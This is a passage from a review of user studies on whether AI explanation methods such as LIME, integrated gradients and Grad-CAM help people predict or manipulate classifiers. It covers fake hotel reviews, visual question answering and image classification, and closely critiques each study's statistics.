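These ranges all include zero but extend further above it than below. If the true effect were five points per step, the difference between an explanation rated 2 and one rated 6 would be about 20 points, which would make ratings quite informative. The study found no evidence that people can tell which explanations will help them, but it was too small to rule out that they can. The researchers conclude that if ratings and prediction are unrelated, asking people about the quality of explanations will not reveal which ones work.

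### Chance, practice and memory

The two significant gains look less secure because they come from 20 comparisons, ten in each of the paper's two results tables. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. If no method had any effect and the ten comparisons in a table were independent, there would still be a 13 per cent chance of a p-value as low as LIME's .014 in that table, and a 28 per cent chance of one as low as Prototype's .032. To account for this, a Bonferroni correction divides the usual .05 threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons the threshold is .005, and neither result meets it.

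Hase and Shen reprint a newsletter summary that points out the missing correction, but the survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) reports as a finding that LIME makes models of tabular data easier to simulate, without mentioning the number of comparisons or the width of the interval. The Bonferroni correction is strict and can hide real effects, so LIME's result is a reasonable basis for a hypothesis about tabular data. Later work, such as *CoAX* (2026), provides further evidence on how people use tabular attributions.

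The small number of participants is a more serious weakness. LIME's result for incomes rests on 179 responses, and since the average test produced about 56, they must have come from three or four students. One student's large improvement could account for much of the gain. The researchers calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the collected data and measures how much the result varies. They resampled both participants and test items, which is the right approach when the same people answer many questions. But three people can be resampled in only ten combinations, and bootstrap intervals based on so few people tend to be too narrow, so the true margins are probably wider than those in the table.

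Practice is another possible cause of the gains, though Hase and Bansal attribute any second-round improvement to the explanations. By the second round of the forward test, participants had studied the 16 examples twice and were seeing every test item for the second time. In the counterfactual test, they were considering edits they had already thought about. No group repeated the tests without explanations, so the study can't show how much practice contributed.

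The changes across all five methods give a rough idea of how much practice helped. In the forward test they average 0.2 points, so practice seems to have had little effect there, unless harm from some explanations cancelled it out. In the counterfactual test all five changes are positive and average 6.1 points. Either every method helped somewhat when participants could look at the explanation beside the input, or a second attempt at the same items raised scores by several points by itself. Prototype's gain of 9.53 points is only about four points above the average of the other four methods, so practice could account for a large part of it. LIME's gain on incomes is about eight points above the average of the other four and is harder to explain by practice.

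Groups that do badly in a first round through bad luck also tend to do better in the second, whatever happens in between. The researchers considered this, but the largest gains came from groups whose first scores were above average or, in one case, just over one point below it, so a bad start is unlikely to explain the gains.

The researchers are also cautious about their null results, saying that some of the methods may help by an amount the study could not detect. All participants who worked on the same dataset received the same items, which made the groups easier to compare but meant that each additional test added less information. The resulting intervals are wide. LIME's interval for reviews, for example, runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about eleven.

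The forward test may also have underestimated the explanations because participants had to rely on memory. Arora and colleagues later reduced this difficulty by alternating between training and test phases. LIME might also have done better in the forward test if the examples had been chosen to cover as much of the model's behaviour as possible. LIME and Anchor both have methods for selecting a small set of such examples, but Hase and Bansal did not use them because the Prototype and Decision Boundary methods have no equivalent.

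Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar forward test on film reviews with a proper control group. They gave 30 crowdworkers 60 reviews each, with explanations for 40 of them, and asked them to predict the classifier's output for the other 20. One group saw explanations from LIME, and another saw explanations based on attention, a set of weights that some neural networks compute for the words of their input. The control group saw words picked at random, so all three groups had the same amount of practice. The classifier had misclassified half of the reviews. Participants predicted correctly 68 per cent of the time with LIME, 69 per cent with attention and 75 per cent with the random words. The differences were not statistically significant, and with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

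## Fake hotel reviews: guessing the classifier's verdict and editing the text to change it

Hase and Bansal had to balance their test items because people judge film reviews well without knowing anything about the classifier. Arora and colleagues instead chose a task that people do badly, telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. They also added a manipulation task. After guessing the classifier's verdict on a review, participants edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence, which they could see change as they worked.

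The reviews come from a well-known dataset that Ott, Choi and colleagues introduced in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and had Mechanical Turk workers write 400 fake reviews of imagined stays at the same hotels. A later extension added 800 negative reviews, half of them fake. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), volunteers correctly judged about 57 per cent of the positive reviews and 61 per cent of the negative ones.

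Arora and colleagues trained two classifiers on these reviews. One is a logistic regression, the kind of linear model in the invented example of "luxury" and "husband". Its features are single words, and a word counts for more if it is frequent in the review and rare in others. The other is BERT, a neural network that had already learned from a large body of general text. The logistic regression was right 87.8 per cent of the time and BERT 89.8 per cent.

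Since people do so much worse than the classifiers, the classifiers must be using associations that most people don't know. This makes the task a good test of whether people can learn such associations from attributions. It also limits how well participants can predict a classifier's verdicts by judging the reviews themselves. Suppose someone tells fake reviews from real ones with 60 per cent accuracy, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of a classifier with 88 per cent accuracy. They will agree with the classifier on 0.60 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.12 of the reviews, or about 58 per cent.

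### Editing with live feedback

Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For a training review, they first read the text and guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake. The screen then showed the verdict and the classifier's confidence. Except in the control groups, it also highlighted the words that had contributed most to the verdict. Participants then had three minutes to edit the review to change the verdict. Three seconds after each edit, the screen updated the verdict, the confidence and any highlights. Editing ended when the verdict flipped or the time ran out.

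Test reviews worked the same way but without highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, which put less strain on memory than Hase and Bansal's forward test. Because participants could still see how each edit changed the classifier's confidence, the test measured both what they had learned and what they could find out by trial and error. The control groups got the same feedback, so any advantage over them should come from the explanations.

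This live access gave participants far more information about the classifier than earlier studies had. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw the classifier's output for about 225 texts over the session, compared with the 16 examples that Hase and Bansal's participants studied.

One review in the paper's illustration begins "Don't stay here! My family and I stayed here for a weekend trip." The classifier labelled it fake, and according to the highlights, "My" and "family" counted towards that verdict. The participant changed "looked" to "were" in a sentence about the rooms, but this lowered the classifier's confidence by only 1.3 points, to 96.8 per cent. To test the highlighted words, they could change "My family and I" to "We" and see whether the confidence fell further.

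That edit is within the rules, which required participants to preserve the experience the review described, so a complaint had to remain a complaint. Participants could paraphrase and could change or remove details unrelated to the quality of the stay, but they couldn't invent relevant ones, such as unfriendly staff. The researchers discarded submissions that deleted half the original words or rewrote almost the whole text, and they checked the rest by hand. An edited review that follows these rules and changes the classifier's verdict is an *adversarial example*, an input with a change that shouldn't affect the answer but does.

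The rules make some correct attributions hard to use. If a classifier weights "dirty" heavily, a participant may replace the word with a synonym but can't remove the complaint. An explanation that highlights pronouns and travelling companions is more useful for this task than one that highlights descriptions of the room, even if both are accurate.

Arora and colleagues measured the share of verdicts that participants flipped and the average reduction in confidence. The second measure also reflects partial knowledge of the classifier, but it depends heavily on the confidence before editing. In a logistic regression, an edit that lowers the log-odds by 1 reduces a confidence of 98 per cent to about 95, and one of 60 per cent to about 36. Groups are therefore comparable only if they edited similar reviews for the same classifier.

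### Seven groups, and a student model for BERT

The researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and screened them with a two-review trial, excluding anyone who guessed within five seconds, skipped the editing, wrote ungrammatically or changed the experience the review described. Those who passed received $20 for the main study, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped verdict. Seven groups of 25 took part, but the researchers later disqualified two people in one group, leaving 173 participants.

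Two groups worked with the logistic regression, a control group and a group that saw each word highlighted according to its weight in the model. These highlights were exact and global, like the weights in the apartment study.

The other five groups worked with BERT. One was again a control group, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw highlights from integrated gradients. The remaining two saw explanations from a student model, a linear classifier that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. To train it, they downloaded about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and recorded BERT's verdict on each one. They didn't need to know which of these reviews were genuine, because the student only had to reproduce BERT's verdicts.

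The student agreed with BERT on 88.2 per cent of the downloaded reviews. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BERT's verdict was "genuine". If BERT had labelled 80 per cent of the reviews genuine, a student that always answered "genuine" would have agreed with it 80 per cent of the time.

One of the two groups saw each review's words highlighted according to the student's weights. The other saw the same highlights and a list of 40 *global cue words*, the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. The list appeared only in the training phase.

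To avoid relying on just ten test reviews, the researchers randomly divided the participants into five cohorts. All cohorts had the same training reviews, but each had its own test reviews. The analysis used a mixed effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of a treatment while allowing for random differences between batches of data:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}}\,x_{\text{treatment}} + \alpha_{\text{cohort}}\,x_{\text{cohort}}$$

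Here $y$ is the outcome, such as the share of verdicts flipped, and $\beta_0$ is its baseline in the control group. The variables $x$ indicate each data point's explanation and cohort. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the estimated effect of the explanation, and $\alpha_{\text{cohort}}$ adjusts for some cohorts having easier reviews than others.

The formula has no term for individual participants, although each person edited ten test reviews and some people are better at editing than others. If the researchers entered each review as a separate data point instead of averaging each person's results, their intervals are somewhat too narrow.

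### No clear gain in guessing

The table gives each group's average results. The flip columns show the percentage of reviews on which participants changed the verdict, and the confidence columns show the average reduction in percentage points.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses (%) | Flips, training | Flips, test | Confidence, training | Confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
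| Linear: its own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT: none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT: LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT: student's weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT: student's weights and cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

All seven groups guessed between 53 and 61 per cent of the verdicts correctly, and none of the explanations made a significant difference. The largest estimated gain was 3.4 points (95 per cent interval −2.0 to 8.8), for the student's weights without the cue words. The scores are close to the 58 per cent that a participant could achieve by ignoring the classifier and judging whether the reviews were fake with 60 per cent accuracy. There is therefore little sign that anyone had learned to predict either classifier.

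Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, because their participants could test the classifier on texts they chose and because even the weights of a linear model didn't help. However, they describe the result as a failure to predict unseen test reviews, whereas the percentages combine guesses from the training and test phases. They pooled the guesses because participants always guessed before seeing any explanation of the review, so the explanation couldn't give away the answer. This is a good reason to think the training guesses are valid, but participants made many of them early on, and the first before they had learned anything about the classifier.

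Pooling all 30 guesses could hide a real improvement. If an explanation's benefit grew steadily from zero at the start of the session to 10 points by the last review, the average would rise by only about 5 points, which is roughly the study's margin of error. Analyzing only the last ten guesses would use less data but would more directly test whether participants had learned to simulate the classifier.

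### Large gains in editing while the highlights were visible

During training, participants who saw the linear model's weights flipped 36.7 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 8.2 per cent in the control group. This would be expected if people used the highlights to decide what to edit. The weights are exact, so deleting a word that counts towards the verdict always moves the log-odds away from it, though perhaps only slightly.

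Two of the BERT explanations also clearly improved editing during training. The student's weights raised the share of flips by an estimated 17.1 points, and the weights and cue words together raised it by 25.6 points. Integrated gradients raised it by 8.8 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 16.9, which implies a p-value of about .03. The gains from integrated gradients would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten comparisons in the training phase (five explanations on two editing measures). LIME had no detectable effect.

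The LIME group followed the highlights most closely at first but gained the least from them. The researchers recorded how often people edited words in the most strongly highlighted fifth of a review. Edits spread evenly over the text would fall there 20 per cent of the time. In the LIME group, 67 per cent of first substitutions and 57 per cent of first deletions fell on these words, compared with 51 and 48 per cent for integrated gradients and 47 and 43 per cent for the student's weights.

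Participants might prefer to edit some of these words even without highlights, since the rules make a phrase like "my husband and I" an obvious target. The 20 per cent benchmark doesn't allow for this preference, so it may exaggerate how much the highlights guided people. But the preference can't explain why Arora and colleagues found that edits to highlighted words contributed less to the reduction in confidence with LIME than with integrated gradients or the student's weights.

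One possible reason is that LIME's linear approximation was inaccurate for BERT, but the researchers didn't measure how accurate the attributions were. Another is that participants often substituted words, and LIME gives no score for the new word, as with Hase and Bansal's "bittersweet" film review. Substitution can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the other groups did it too.

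### What remained once the highlights were gone

The test phase is the better measure of learning because participants no longer had highlights to follow. The table shows each explanation's estimated effect in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals, compared with the control group for the same classifier.

| Explanation | Extra flips, test phase | Extra reduction in confidence, test phase |
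|---|---|---|
| Linear: its own weights | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| BERT: LIME | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| BERT: integrated gradients | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| BERT: student's weights | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT: student's weights and cue words | **+18.7 (10.8 to 26.6)** | **+14.3 (8.7 to 19.9)** |

Only the group with the cue words did significantly better than its control group. The LIME estimates are negative, and their intervals rule out gains of more than about 4 points in flips and 3 points in confidence. The evidence on integrated gradients is less conclusive, since the data are compatible with a gain of 9 points in flips.

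Arora and colleagues make a stronger claim about the linear model than this table supports. In the text, they report that seeing the weights in training helped participants lower the model's confidence by a further 3.0 points in the test phase (p < .05). Their regression gives 2.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, and their table marks the p-value as below .1.

The discrepancy may come from the method of comparison. The 3.0 points in the text match the simple difference between the two group averages, 8.9 and 5.9, and the paper's intervals for those averages imply a p-value of roughly .02. The regression also allows for differences between cohorts, and its interval implies a p-value of about .07. The researchers chose the regression for this purpose, so its result should take precedence. It suggests that participants learned something useful from the weights but doesn't establish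 it.

Even if the gain is real, it is small and didn't help participants flip more verdicts. The group with weights flipped 16.0 per cent of the test reviews and the control group 15.0 per cent. The edits made with weights may have lowered the classifier's confidence without pushing the total past the threshold, as deleting only "husband" did in the invented example.

The student's weights without the cue words are a similar case. The paper's text describes them as helping people manipulate BERT in both phases, but in the regression the test-phase gains of 7.3 points in flips and 5.0 points in confidence both miss the .05 significance threshold. The abstract reports that people could "effectively manipulate" BERT with the student's attributions. For the test phase, this is well supported only when the attributions include the list of cue words.

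The effect of the complete explanation is much better supported. Participants who had seen the highlights and the cue words flipped 31.6 per cent of BERT's verdicts in the test phase, compared with 12.4 per cent in the control group. Both intervals would exclude zero even if they were twice as wide, so the result is probably not due to the choice of statistical model or the number of comparisons. But this was a single experiment on one dataset, with about 25 people in each group.

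The researchers didn't directly test whether adding the list to the student's highlights helped. The group averages suggest that it did, because the test-phase reduction in confidence was 8.7 points larger with the list (interval very roughly 3 to 14 points).

Participants with the list were by far the best at editing, but they guessed BERT's verdicts no better than the control group (55.7 per cent correct, against 57.1 per cent for the control group). This is the study's clearest support for Arora and colleagues' argument that people can make effective edits without being able to simulate the classifier. The comparison would be stronger if the guessing results, like the editing results, came only from the test phase.

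### Why forty words might have worked

One explanation is that a short list is easier to remember than highlights scattered over 20 reviews. The results fit this: for the group with the list, the estimated effect on confidence fell from 19.1 points in training to 14.3 in the test phase, so about three quarters of it remained. Less than half remained for the student's weights alone, and about a fifth for the linear model's own weights, even though these described the model exactly. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the test reviews differed from the training reviews and most of the test-phase estimates are imprecise.

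Participants also used the list. In the test phase, 18.2 per cent of insertions and 23.7 per cent of deletions included a cue word, slightly more than the 17.1 and 21.2 per cent in training. The paper does not report these figures for people who never saw the list, so some edits may have included cue words by coincidence. Participants worked online and unsupervised, so they might also have copied the words down. In that case the list would still have been useful, but the test phase would not show that they had learned it.

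The student's weights are global, while LIME and integrated gradients give local scores, and this difference may also have mattered. But global scope was not enough by itself, because the linear model's weights were also global and their benefits largely disappeared in the test phase.

The choice of groups makes it hard to separate these explanations. No group saw cue words for the linear model, for which the list would have been exactly right. No group saw the list without highlights, or a list compiled from LIME's scores over many reviews. Any of these lists might have worked just as well, which would mean the benefit came from the list format and not from the student.

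It is also unclear whether participants learned about BERT in particular. BERT is right about nine times in ten, so words typical of fake reviews will usually increase its confidence that a review is fake. A list of such words would help people manipulate any accurate classifier, even if nobody had examined that classifier to make the list. The researchers could have tested this with a group that saw cue words from a linear model trained on the true labels. If that group had done as well, participants would have been learning more about hotel reviews than about BERT.

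### Using explanations to find the fakes

Earlier studies used the same dataset to test whether explanations help people recognise fake reviews themselves. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each of nine versions of the task. Each worker judged 20 reviews after three practice examples. The explanations came from a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a weight, as logistic regression does. This classifier was right 87 per cent of the time.

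Workers who had no help were right 51.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Highlighting the ten most important words improved accuracy slightly. The highlights didn't show whether a word counted towards "fake" or "genuine", because Lai and Tan didn't want to give away the verdict. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were common in the fake practice example and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Lai and Tan suspect that without such examples the highlights might not have helped at all.

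Showing the classifier's verdict made a larger difference, as these results show.

| Help shown with the review | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1 |
| Verdict | 61.9 |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5 |
| Verdict and statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6 |

The heatmap raised accuracy by more than 10 points over the verdict alone, but this doesn't show that it helped people understand the classifier. Participants who saw it agreed with the verdict 78.7 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right on 87 per cent of the reviews. If they had agreed equally often with right and wrong verdicts, they would have been correct on 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 of the reviews, or about 71 per cent. How often they followed the classifier can therefore explain nearly all of their actual score of 72.5 per cent. A heatmap over randomly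 chosen words also raised agreement above its level with the verdict alone, to 73.4 per cent. The real heatmap had a significantly larger effect, so its content had some influence.

None of this measures simulation, because participants who can see the classifier's verdict don't have to predict it. A participant who always copied the verdict would have judged 87 per cent of the reviews correctly without understanding the classifier.

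Lai, Liu and Tan later used a training phase in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which makes their work closer to that of Arora and colleagues. They preregistered three experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in six groups of 80. In the first, five groups took a short tutorial, then judged 20 reviews without help. The tutorials were written guidelines, ten reviews with highlights, or both. The guidelines summarised published findings about the dataset, for example that fake reviews mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones contain more detail about space and location.

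Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time after a tutorial, whichever one they had seen. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples were significantly better than no tutorial. Two algorithms designed to choose more informative examples, including one that Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed with LIME, did no better than random choice. Still, 74 per cent of participants called the tutorials useful, a higher opinion than these results justify.

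Lai and colleagues had also asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud while they did the task. Of the 12 who saw examples with highlights, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why particular words suggested that a review was genuine or deceptive. According to the researchers, "Chicago" suggests deception because people who imagine a stay have no specific places to mention and tend to name the city instead. Without such reasons, the students had only separate word associations, which are a poor basis for judging a whole review but may be enough to lower a classifier's confidence one word at a time.

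In the second experiment, everyone completed a tutorial with guidelines and examples, and most groups also had help during the test. Highlights in a single colour made no significant difference. Highlights in two colours, red for words that suggest a fake review and green for words that suggest a genuine one, raised accuracy from about 60 to 70 per cent. Also showing the classifier's verdict produced no further significant gain. The colours already reveal much of the verdict, since the classifier probably labelled a review with mostly red words as fake.

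The third experiment compared sources of highlights, with and without a tutorial. Participants were best at finding fakes with the weights of a linear support vector machine, less good with LIME's scores for BERT and worst with BERT's attention weights, although BERT was the more accurate classifier (90.9 per cent, against 86.3). The attention highlights had only one colour, because attention weights are never negative, and this alone could explain why they came last. LIME's highlights had two colours and still did worse than the linear weights. Highlights from a linear model also beat LIME's highlights for BERT during training in Arora and colleagues' editing task.

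Lai and colleagues suggested that future explanations should let people remove or add words and see how the prediction changes. Arora and colleagues gave all their participants this ability, including the control groups, so their study measures what explanations add to it but not how much the ability itself helps. Measuring that would require another control group that saw the verdicts on the same reviews but could not edit them.

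## Image models: heatmaps as a guide to what the model will answer

A highlighted word in a hotel review shows what the classifier responded to, but a heatmap on a photograph marks only a location. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still has to work out whether the network responded to the ear's shape, size or colour. Three studies tested whether heatmaps help people predict an image model's output. The results range from no detectable benefit to a gain of about 20 percentage points. The largest gain came with a network that judged animals by their background, so viewers needed to know little more than the location to predict its output.

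### A model that answers questions about photographs

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a visual question answering (VQA) model, which answers written questions about photographs. The model chooses from 1,000 possible answers and behaves in some odd but regular ways. For example, when asked about the colour of the grass, it may give the dominant colour of the picture even if the picture contains no grass.

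The participants were 280 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", and 100 photographs, 50 in the training phase and 50 in the test phase. Some workers had to predict the model's exact answer from 1,000 options, a task called forward simulation. Others only had to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

The researchers first measured how much simple feedback helped. After each guess in the training phase, some workers learned what the model had answered or whether it had been right. In the test phase, these workers predicted 51.1 per cent of the model's answers exactly, compared with 21.3 per cent for workers without feedback. On the easier task, feedback raised accuracy from 62.7 to about 76 per cent.

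Part of the gain on exact answers came from learning the model's vocabulary. Nobody could know in advance that the model answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than clock times. But always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored only 31.4 per cent on average. Workers with feedback scored about 20 points higher, so they must also have learned how the answers depend on the picture.

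Workers who got feedback and one of three types of explanation did not differ significantly from workers who got feedback alone, on either task. The first type was a heatmap of the model's attention over the photograph and over the words of the question. The second was a heatmap from Grad-CAM, an attribution method for image networks that scores coarse regions of the picture. The third was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried giving explanations only in the training phase, and only in the test phase to workers without feedback. Neither made a significant difference.

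In the main comparison, workers could see the heatmap of the photograph they were being tested on. Grad-CAM drew that heatmap for the model's top answer, so it could have hinted at that answer. As in the apartment study, this possible hint makes the lack of a gain more convincing. But the study had at least ten conditions, so the average group had fewer than 30 workers. It could easily detect effects as large as those of feedback, but it could have missed a gain of a few points.

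The heatmaps did contain information about the model's failures. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap was 73.1 per cent accurate at predicting whether the model would be right. A similar network given ordinary image features instead of the heatmap was 65 per cent accurate. These networks learned from a large share of the dataset, whereas the workers had 50 examples. The researchers admit that when they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. One worker remarked that the model could look at the right spot and still get the answer wrong.

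### Cats and horses

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a small benefit from heatmaps in an online experiment with 64 people from technical backgrounds. The classifier could report up to 20 kinds of object in a photograph. Participants predicted, for each of 14 photographs, whether it would report a cat or, in half of the cases, a horse.

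Each of the 14 photographs came with 12 similar examples and the classifier's outputs for them. The classifier had correctly found the animal in six examples, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw a heatmap beside each example. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from the network's output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each pixel contributed to it. Independently of this, half the participants saw the classifier's numerical scores for each example.

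The test photographs had no heatmaps that could give away the model's answers, and the examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorise them. Participants who saw heatmaps on the examples predicted 60.7 per cent of the model's answers correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not (p = 0.045). The 95 per cent interval for the gain, calculated from the test statistic, is about 0.1 to 11 points. On 14 photographs, the estimated gain of 5.6 points is less than one extra correct answer per person. The numerical scores had no significant effect.

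Both groups scored below the 71 per cent that a participant would have achieved by always predicting that the classifier would report the animal. It did so, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 photographs. Participants could have learned this strategy from the examples, because the classifier had reported the animal in nine out of every 12. They seem instead to have judged for themselves whether the animal was there. In 67 per cent of cases they predicted that the classifier would be correct, but it was correct on only 43 per cent of the photographs. Their accuracy was 79 per cent on correct detections, 47 per cent on false alarms and 37 per cent on missed animals.

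The heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what participants noticed. Before each prediction, participants listed features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. In the groups with heatmaps, 84 per cent of these were parts of the animal or other things a heatmap could highlight, such as legs, outline or a saddle, compared with 55 per cent in the groups without heatmaps. Participants without heatmaps more often mentioned the background or the colours.

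This shift in attention may have had a drawback. Contrast and lighting can affect a network's classification, but they are properties of the whole image, so a heatmap can't mark them. A heatmap is also nearly useless for explaining why the network missed an animal, because it shows the evidence the network found, and a miss usually happens because of evidence it didn't find. Alqaraawi and colleagues add that even a participant who has correctly learned that the classifier uses a horse's legs doesn't know how far the score would fall without them.

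The result is also fragile because all participants judged the same 14 photographs, and the statistical test accounts for chance differences between people but not between photographs. A different set of cats and horses might have produced a larger gain or none.

### Three kinds of image, six kinds of heatmap

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) is the largest of the three studies. It compared six attribution methods on three pairs of image classes, with each pair chosen to represent a different reason for wanting an explanation.

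The first pair was huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues had used such a classifier to demonstrate LIME, and asked people whether they trusted it before and after seeing explanations. The classifier learned from biased photographs, so it relies on the background, such as snow or grass, and largely ignores the animal. The heatmaps should help people discover this bias.

The second pair was leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, which lay people can't tell apart by shape. The network uses fine details such as the leaf's veins and edge. The aim was to test whether heatmaps can teach people a strategy they don't already know.

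The third pair was kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers chose this pair because ResNet50, a widely used network, often confuses the two, and they wanted to see whether heatmaps help people anticipate its mistakes. The network was wrong on half of the fox images that participants saw and half of the husky and wolf images, the same proportion that Hase and Bansal used.

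Integrated gradients was one of the six methods. Three others also rely on the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. The plain gradient, which the paper calls Saliency, uses its size as the score. Gradient × input multiplies that size by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the image 80 times and averages the gradients, which makes the heatmap less speckled:

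$$\Phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla_x f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers one patch of the image at a time, each a tenth of the image's width, and records how far the output falls. The sixth method, Grad-CAM, works on the last layer of the network that still preserves the layout of the image. This layer consists of several small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$. Grad-CAM gives each one a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient over its $Z$ cells, and adds the weighted maps together:

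$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \Phi(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

It then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heatmap is smooth and easy to read but can't pick out anything as thin as a leaf vein.

### What participants could see during the test

Each dataset had eight groups of about 30 people from Mechanical Turk. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method, and a baseline group saw none. The eighth group saw heatmaps unrelated to the network, produced by a model of human vision that marks whatever tends to catch the eye. Nobody took part in more than one condition, so practice could not favour the groups with heatmaps, as it might have in Hase and Bansal's study.

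A session lasted five to eight minutes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, except in the baseline group, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the network's output for seven new images. In total, they studied 15 images and made 21 predictions.

The test images had no heatmaps. During each test, participants could look back at the five training examples they had just studied. This meant they had less to remember, and it didn't reintroduce leakage, because a heatmap of one image can't reveal the network's output for another.

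The researchers collected data from 1,150 people but analysed only 723. The rest had failed a practice task, a quiz about the instructions or one of three attention checks, in which a "new" image was one of the examples still available on the screen. Participants did the practice task and the quiz before joining a group, so excluding those who failed could not make the groups unequal. The attention checks came afterwards, so those exclusions could have made the groups unequal if more people failed in some groups than in others.

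### The utility score

To compare methods, Colin and colleagues divide the simulation accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps by that of people who trained without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for a test image $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a participant who has studied $K$ examples with heatmaps. The notation $\psi^{(0)}$ is slightly misleading, because it refers to participants who have studied the same $K$ examples without heatmaps. A value of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

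The overall utility combines the scores for 5, 10 and 15 examples. It is defined as the area under the curve of these three scores, but the published values match, to within rounding, the group's average accuracy over the three tests divided by the baseline group's average. For example, Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves has a utility of 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34.

Utility is a ratio, so its maximum depends on the baseline group's accuracy. On leaves, that group was right 75.2 per cent of the time, so perfect predictions would have a utility of only 1.33. This makes utility hard to compare across datasets, so accuracy is more informative. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the results of the three tests, with utility in brackets. Bold marks a significant gain over the baseline group after correcting for the number of comparisons.

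| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6 (0.95) | 76.7 (1.02) | 56.1 (0.94) |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 (1.06) | **84.8 (1.13)** | 60.0 (1.00) |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 (1.06) | 79.6 (1.05) | 56.7 (0.95) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 (1.15) | **83.4 (1.11)** | 58.7 (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0 (1.20)** | **85.0 (1.13)** | 55.6 (0.93) |
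| Occlusion | **74.9 (1.22)** | 82.6 (1.10) | 55.4 (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5 (1.34)** | 82.6 (1.10) | 53.7 (0.90) |

### Large gains on a biased classifier, smaller ones on leaves

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on huskies and wolves (p < 0.001) is among the strongest evidence that any attribution method helps people with forward simulation. The lead was about 20 points in each of the three tests, so people without heatmaps did not catch up as they saw more examples. The task suits heatmaps unusually well because, when several of them highlight the snow rather than the animal, a participant can guess the rule at once and apply it to any new photograph.

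On leaves, the best heatmaps raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Most of the advantage came early. After five examples, the group with plain gradients was right 83.2 per cent of the time and the baseline group 70.1 per cent. By the third test, the figures were 82.4 and 78.6 per cent. The heatmaps may have sped up learning more than they raised final accuracy, although the SmoothGrad group still led by almost eight points at the end.

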